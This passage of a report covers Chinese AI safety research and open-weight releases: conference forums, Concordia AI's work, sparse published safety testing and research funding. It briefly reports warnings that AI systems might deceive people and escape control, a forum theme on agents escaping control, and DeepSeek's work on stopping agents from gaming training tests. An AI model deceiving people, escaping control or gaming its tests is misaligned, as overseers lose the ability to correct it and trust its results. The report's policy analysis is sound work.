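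Many of the same people had called for research on "safe-by-design" AI in a joint statement in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI reports that the signatories, including Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, warned that future systems might deceive people and escape their control. Prominent Chinese scientists emphasise loss of control most in these statements, but Concordia AI and Z.ai did not include it in their list of risks that open release makes worse. Researchers who follow the scientists' priorities could therefore work on AI safety for years without studying tampering.

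### Open weights at the 2026 conference

Concordia AI's forum at the World AI Conference brought together more than 20 experts on 19 July 2026. Sina's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026) lists the forum's themes as monitoring frontier risks, agents that escape control and the emergencies this could cause, and risk management from a global perspective. The themes of Concordia AI's 2024 forum were safety research, testing, guidance and international cooperation. Neither forum had a separate theme on open weights.

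Open weights came up in the forum's discussion in 2026. The title of Concordia AI's summary lists them first among three subjects, ahead of self-improving AI and global governance. The speakers named there are Yoshua Bengio, Alondra Nelson, Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan and Amandeep Singh Gill. The subject would have been hard to avoid, because Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 three days before the forum and promised to publish the weights.

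Concordia's interest in open-weight models predated Kimi K3. Earlier in the year, it had run a workshop with Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani on managing the risks of these models, at a conference on safe and ethical AI in Paris. In September it published an analysis of whether it is safe for China to open its best models, and in November it published the framework it wrote with Z.ai. By the end of 2026, Concordia was paying more attention to open weights than its forum themes suggest, though it is only one organisation and had already published a report on responsible open release in 2024.

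AI safety in general became more prominent at the conference after R1. In 2025, one of the main sessions focused on safety for the first time. The number of forums on AI safety and governance barely changed, with Concordia AI counting 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

### Unpublished work and the money behind research

Counts of papers leave out any safety work that companies do privately, which could be a lot. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 specific models, nine of which had results available by launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models, but the companies may have tested some of them without publishing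 anything.

The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are on their most important models, because the 857 include releases from years when models could do much less harm. The nine are more informative, because when a company publishes a model's weights on launch day, later safety results can't help outsiders object before the weights are public.

Some of the safety work that becomes public has an obvious commercial use. DeepSeek has worked on stopping agents from gaming the tests used to train them, according to Concordia AI. That work makes agents more useful to customers, so DeepSeek had reason to do it whether or not it published its models' weights.

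Funding may also steer researchers away from open release. In an essay quoted by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino wrote that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs. Foreign non-profits must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and Corvino argues that the rules favour established institutions. National figures on donations don't separate AI safety from other scientific research, so it is hard to check how little reaches independent groups. Most of these arrangements predate R1.

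Safety companies depend on paying customers. A business that runs a chatbot may buy a filter to avoid trouble with regulators. Safeguards that survive retraining are harder to sell, because most of the people they protect have no connection to the developer or the downloader. Without a grant or a rule requiring such safeguards, a Chinese researcher wanting to work on them would probably need a post at a university or a state laboratory. Shanghai AI Laboratory alone already co-authors about one in ten of the country's frontier safety papers.
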